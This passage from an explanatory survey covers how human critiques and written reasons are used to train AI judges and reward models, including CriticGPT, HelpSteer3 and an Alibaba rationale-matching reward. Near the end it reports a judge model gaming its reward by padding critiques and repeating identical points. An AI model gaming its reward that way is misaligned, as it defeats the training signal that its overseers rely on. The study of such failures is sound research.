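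Contractors tended to score their own descriptions higher than independent raters did, so in the final evaluation nobody rated their own critique. They agreed well on whether a critique mentioned a planted bug, but often disagreed on which of two critiques was better overall. Agreement was lowest on ordinary code with no known bug. Critic models trained without planted bugs did much worse, and the team suspects that the inconsistent ratings caused this.

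In 2024, contractors preferred critiques by the model CriticGPT to those of other contractors 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs, and more than 80% of the time on planted ones. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people made fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know a particular software library, and some bugs were hard to spot. The researchers add that better human reviewers surely exist, though these were typical of the ones OpenAI employed.

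People still had the advantage of inventing far fewer bugs and making fewer trivial complaints. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, with fewer invented bugs than the model's critiques. These figures describe critics built on GPT-4 and are now dated, but the trade-off between a long list of criticisms and a reliable one remains.

The evidence that better critiques lead reviewers to better labels was mixed. The team ran a version of CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that an annotator had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters substantially lowered the rating of 6% of flawless-rated answers. The figures aren't directly comparable because the first covers only answers the critic had flagged. Reading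 a critique can also lead someone to lower the rating of a good answer.

A stricter experiment used programming problems with automatic tests, so each solution was known to be right or wrong. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution from a pair, without running the code. Critiques did not significantly improve their choices.

### Feedback that somebody has to use

NVIDIA collected critiques on a much larger scale to accompany the preference data described in the previous section. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released written feedback from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries on 81,642 model responses. The rules on qualifications and language models were much the same as for the preference data. Scale AI, again the contractor for the English-language work, sets pay by project, skill and local living costs.

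Each annotator wrote 2 to 10 sentences (50 to 250 words) in English. The first sentence had to be a grade, from "The response is not helpful" to "The response is perfectly helpful", and the rest explained it. The feedback averaged 438 characters, or perhaps 75 words, which is close to the 50-word minimum. Feedback on programming was the longest, averaging 519 characters, probably because annotators could test the code and report specific errors.

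As with the preference data, the researchers kept only the three annotators whose grades were closest. The researchers had read some of the early feedback and concluded that the outliers were usually wrong, though they don't say how much they read.

A separate group of annotators then edited the responses to follow the feedback. Editing tests whether a critique is specific enough to act on, which a rating can't do, because an editor can do nothing with "needs improvement". The team excluded responses that most annotators had called perfect, because there was nothing to fix, and those that most had called not helpful, because they needed rewriting from scratch.

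Many early editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they disliked. These edits shortened responses by an average of 122 characters. The researchers suspect that editors found it easier to delete text than to write it. They had this work redone, then trained a reward model to tell good edits from bad ones, using 3,274 responses that had both.

Editors also had to summarise their changes. A language model compared each summary with the feedback, and the team dropped any feedback that the summary didn't address. The summaries were also rationales, and the team used them to identify which feedback had been useful.

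Wang and colleagues used the data to train one model to write feedback like the annotators' and another to edit responses based on that feedback. They then applied both models to answers from a version of Llama. The table compares this method with other ways of revising the same answers on two automatically scored benchmarks.

| How the answer was revised | Easy questions (AlpacaEval) | Hard questions (Arena Hard) |
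|---|---|---|
| No revision | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| The original model criticised and edited its own answer | 64.6 | 84.6 |
| Trained feedback model and trained editor | 62.8 | 87.0 |
| The same, without the editor's final stage of training | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Editor trained on the same edits but without the feedback | 67.4 | 84.5 |

The last two rows are the closest test of what the feedback added, because the editors learned from the same edits. With feedback, scores rose 1.9 points on hard questions and fell 3 points on easy ones. The hard-question scores have margins of about 1.5 points either way, so that gain is uncertain.

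The original model's critiques of its own answers were four to five times as long as the trained model's, and in them it often asked for more detail. Its answers grew from about 2,200 characters to 3,600 as it revised them. Training on human feedback therefore at least taught the model to be brief, although the study did not directly compare critiques by people with critiques by models.

The researchers also had three in-house annotators per question compare the original answers with revisions from a larger version of the system. The annotators rated the revised answer better on 16 of the 44 usable questions, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. If the revisions made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 9% of the time.

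### Rewarding a model for matching a person's reason

HelpSteer3's feedback model was trained to imitate feedback written by people. Imitation had worked badly for NVIDIA's earlier preference judge, which did better when trained only on the verdict. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model instead writes its own critique, and a second model checks it against one written by a person.

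The team, from Alibaba, wanted to fix a problem with training on the label alone. A judge that has only two responses to choose from will be right half the time by guessing, and it earns the same reward for a lucky guess as for a sound argument. The researchers call the human text "critiques", but it consists of the one- or two-sentence justifications from HelpSteer3-Preference. These are available for 36,255 of the 164,062 comparisons used in training. For each of them, training works as follows:

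1. The judge reads both responses, writes a critique and picks one.
2. GPT-5 mini reads the judge's critique and the person's. If the judge has repeated the same point several times, the critique scores zero.
3. Otherwise, GPT-5 mini counts the key arguments in each text, meaning those strong enough to decide the choice by themselves. If the person named a fatal error, that is the only one that counts.
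4. It counts the matches. Two arguments match if they make the same point about the same response.
5. It combines the share of the judge's arguments that match (precision) and the share of the person's that the judge found (recall) into an F1 score.
6. If the F1 score is above 0.5, the judge earns a bonus.

Four invented cases show how strict the threshold is.

| Person's arguments | Judge's arguments | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 | Bonus |
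|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | Yes |

The annotators wrote little, so many of their justifications probably contain only one key argument. A judge that includes that argument but adds two other decisive points gets no bonus, even if both points are true. This keeps critiques short, but it also penalises a judge for making valid points that the annotator didn't write down.

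The complete reward is:

- R = −1 if the output breaks the required format
- R = 0 if the judge picks the wrong response
- R = 1 + λ × R_process if the judge picks the right response

R_process is 1 if the judge earned the bonus and 0 otherwise, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. With λ at 0.5, a right choice earns 1.5 with a matching critique and 1 without one. Wrong choices never earn the bonus, because the team had found that their critiques almost never matched. Accuracy fell when the researchers gave the bonus whether or not the choice was right.

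The bonus for matching the person's reason matters most on easy comparisons. The judge makes eight attempts at each comparison, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. If all eight pick the right response, a reward based only on the label is 1 every time, and the judge learns nothing. With the bonus, the attempts that matched the person's reason still score higher.

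### What the bonus added

Wang and colleagues trained two otherwise identical judges, with and without the bonus, and tested how often each picked the better response.

| Test | Label only | Label and bonus |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 71.3% | 73.8% |
| RewardBench 2 | 54.4% | 57.6% |
| SCAN-HPD (mixed tasks) | 67.1% | 68.2% |
| HREF (following instructions) | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| LitBench (creative writing) | 65.4% | 65.8% |
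| WQ-Arena (general writing) | 53.1% | 54.2% |
| WPB (writing in several genres) | 53.3% | 55.2% |

The bonus raised scores on all seven tests, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the second judge, but that judge's seven scores average 63.4%. The average gain over label-only training is therefore about 1.9 points, not the 3.2 points that the printed averages imply.

The difference was larger when the team used each judge to train another model. Four language models then compared the two trained models' answers. On average, they rated the answer from the model trained with the bonus judge better 52% of the time and the other model's answer better 39% of the time, with the rest ties. The model trained with the bonus judge also gave shorter answers, which makes it less likely that padding explains the result.

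Most of the training comparisons had labels but no human text. Giving the bonus on some comparisons and a label-only reward on the others did worse than using labels alone. The team therefore trained another model on the comparisons with human text to predict the reward, updated it as the judge changed, and used its predictions for the rest. In a smaller experiment, using human text for half the data and predictions for the other half worked about as well as using human text for all of it.

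The judge also learned to exploit the scoring. When the team scored only recall, the judge listed as many criticisms as possible, which made it more likely to include the person's. After long training under the F1 score, it began repeating identical points, so the team added the check for repetition.

### How good the human answer key is

The argument for the bonus depends on the finding that judges often choose correctly for bad reasons. The team found flawed critiques in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but it counted a critique as flawed if it didn't match the annotator's. Annotators who agree on a label often give different reasons for it, so some of these critiques may have been sound.

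The researchers tested the measure on 49 critiques they had marked correct or incorrect by hand. GPT-5 mini agreed with them on 24 when it judged the critiques unaided, and on 42 when it compared each critique's key arguments with the human annotator's. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement rose from 36 to 45. This is the most direct evidence that a human reason contains something a capable model would not work out from the two responses. But if the researchers could see the annotator's reason while marking, they may have favoured critiques that resembled it.

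They also acknowledge that reasons from one group of annotators may suit other regions and cultures less well. A judge trained this way learns to judge by what HelpSteer3's annotators tended to mention, which could include reasons they gave because those were easy to put into words.

### Machine-written rationales and reasons from a list

Language models can also write the reasons. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just et al., 2024) used a language model to add a reason for each choice in existing preference datasets. It reported that training on the choices and reasons together required less data and produced models that were less long-winded and less likely to invent facts. The method required no extra work from annotators, but the generated reasons can't show why the original annotators made their choices.

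A person can also give a reason without writing any text. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) taught a program to drive in a racing game. The program first learned a simulator from recorded drives. A person then drove for a few minutes in the simulator, where accidents did no harm. The person compared pairs of short clips from those drives and said which clip was better and whether each was safe.

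The safety answer changes how strongly the preference counts. The table uses the paper's example weights for a person who does not prefer the second clip.

| Answer | Training target for "the first clip is better" |
|---|---|
| Prefers the first clip because the second is unsafe | 1 |
| Prefers the first clip for any other reason | 0.75 |
| No preference | 0.5 |

The reward model gives every moment of a clip a score and adds the scores up. Its predicted probability p that the first clip is better depends on the difference between the two totals. With μ as the target, training minimises:

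loss = −μ log p − (1 − μ) log(1 − p)

At a target of 0.75, the loss is lowest when p is also 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. Widening the gap further raises the loss. At a target of 1, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing unsafe clips further below safe ones.

Kazantzidis and colleagues report that in experiments with real users, these justifications could significantly improve safety, but sometimes reduced performance or another kind of safety. Each justification works as a second label. Its extra influence comes from a weight the researchers chose, and it can cover only concerns they listed.

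### Where a gain in training comes from

A preference label records only which response the annotator preferred, while a written reason can include why, such as a false date in the other response. If a model trained on both labels and reasons does better than one trained on labels alone, the reasons probably supplied information that the labels lack.

That gain does not show that writing reasons made the labels more accurate. Both judges in the Alibaba experiment learned from the same labels, including the 36,255 that HelpSteer3's annotators had justified in writing. If writing reasons improved those labels, both judges benefited equally, so comparing them would not show the improvement.

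The gain also does not show that annotators reported their real reasons. As with Zaidan's highlights, a post-hoc rationale can be just as useful for training a model if it points to something real in the text. An honest reason may also be poor training material, for example when an annotator admits preferring an answer because it was longer.

It is still unclear whether a person has to write the text. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba say that human critiques may be unnecessary, and the study by Just and colleagues, which used machine-written rationales, suggests the same. A direct test would keep the labels fixed and train one judge to match the annotators' reasons and another to match reasons that a language model wrote for the same choices. If the two did equally well, requesters could stop paying annotators to write reasons for training, unless requiring reasons also improved the labels.
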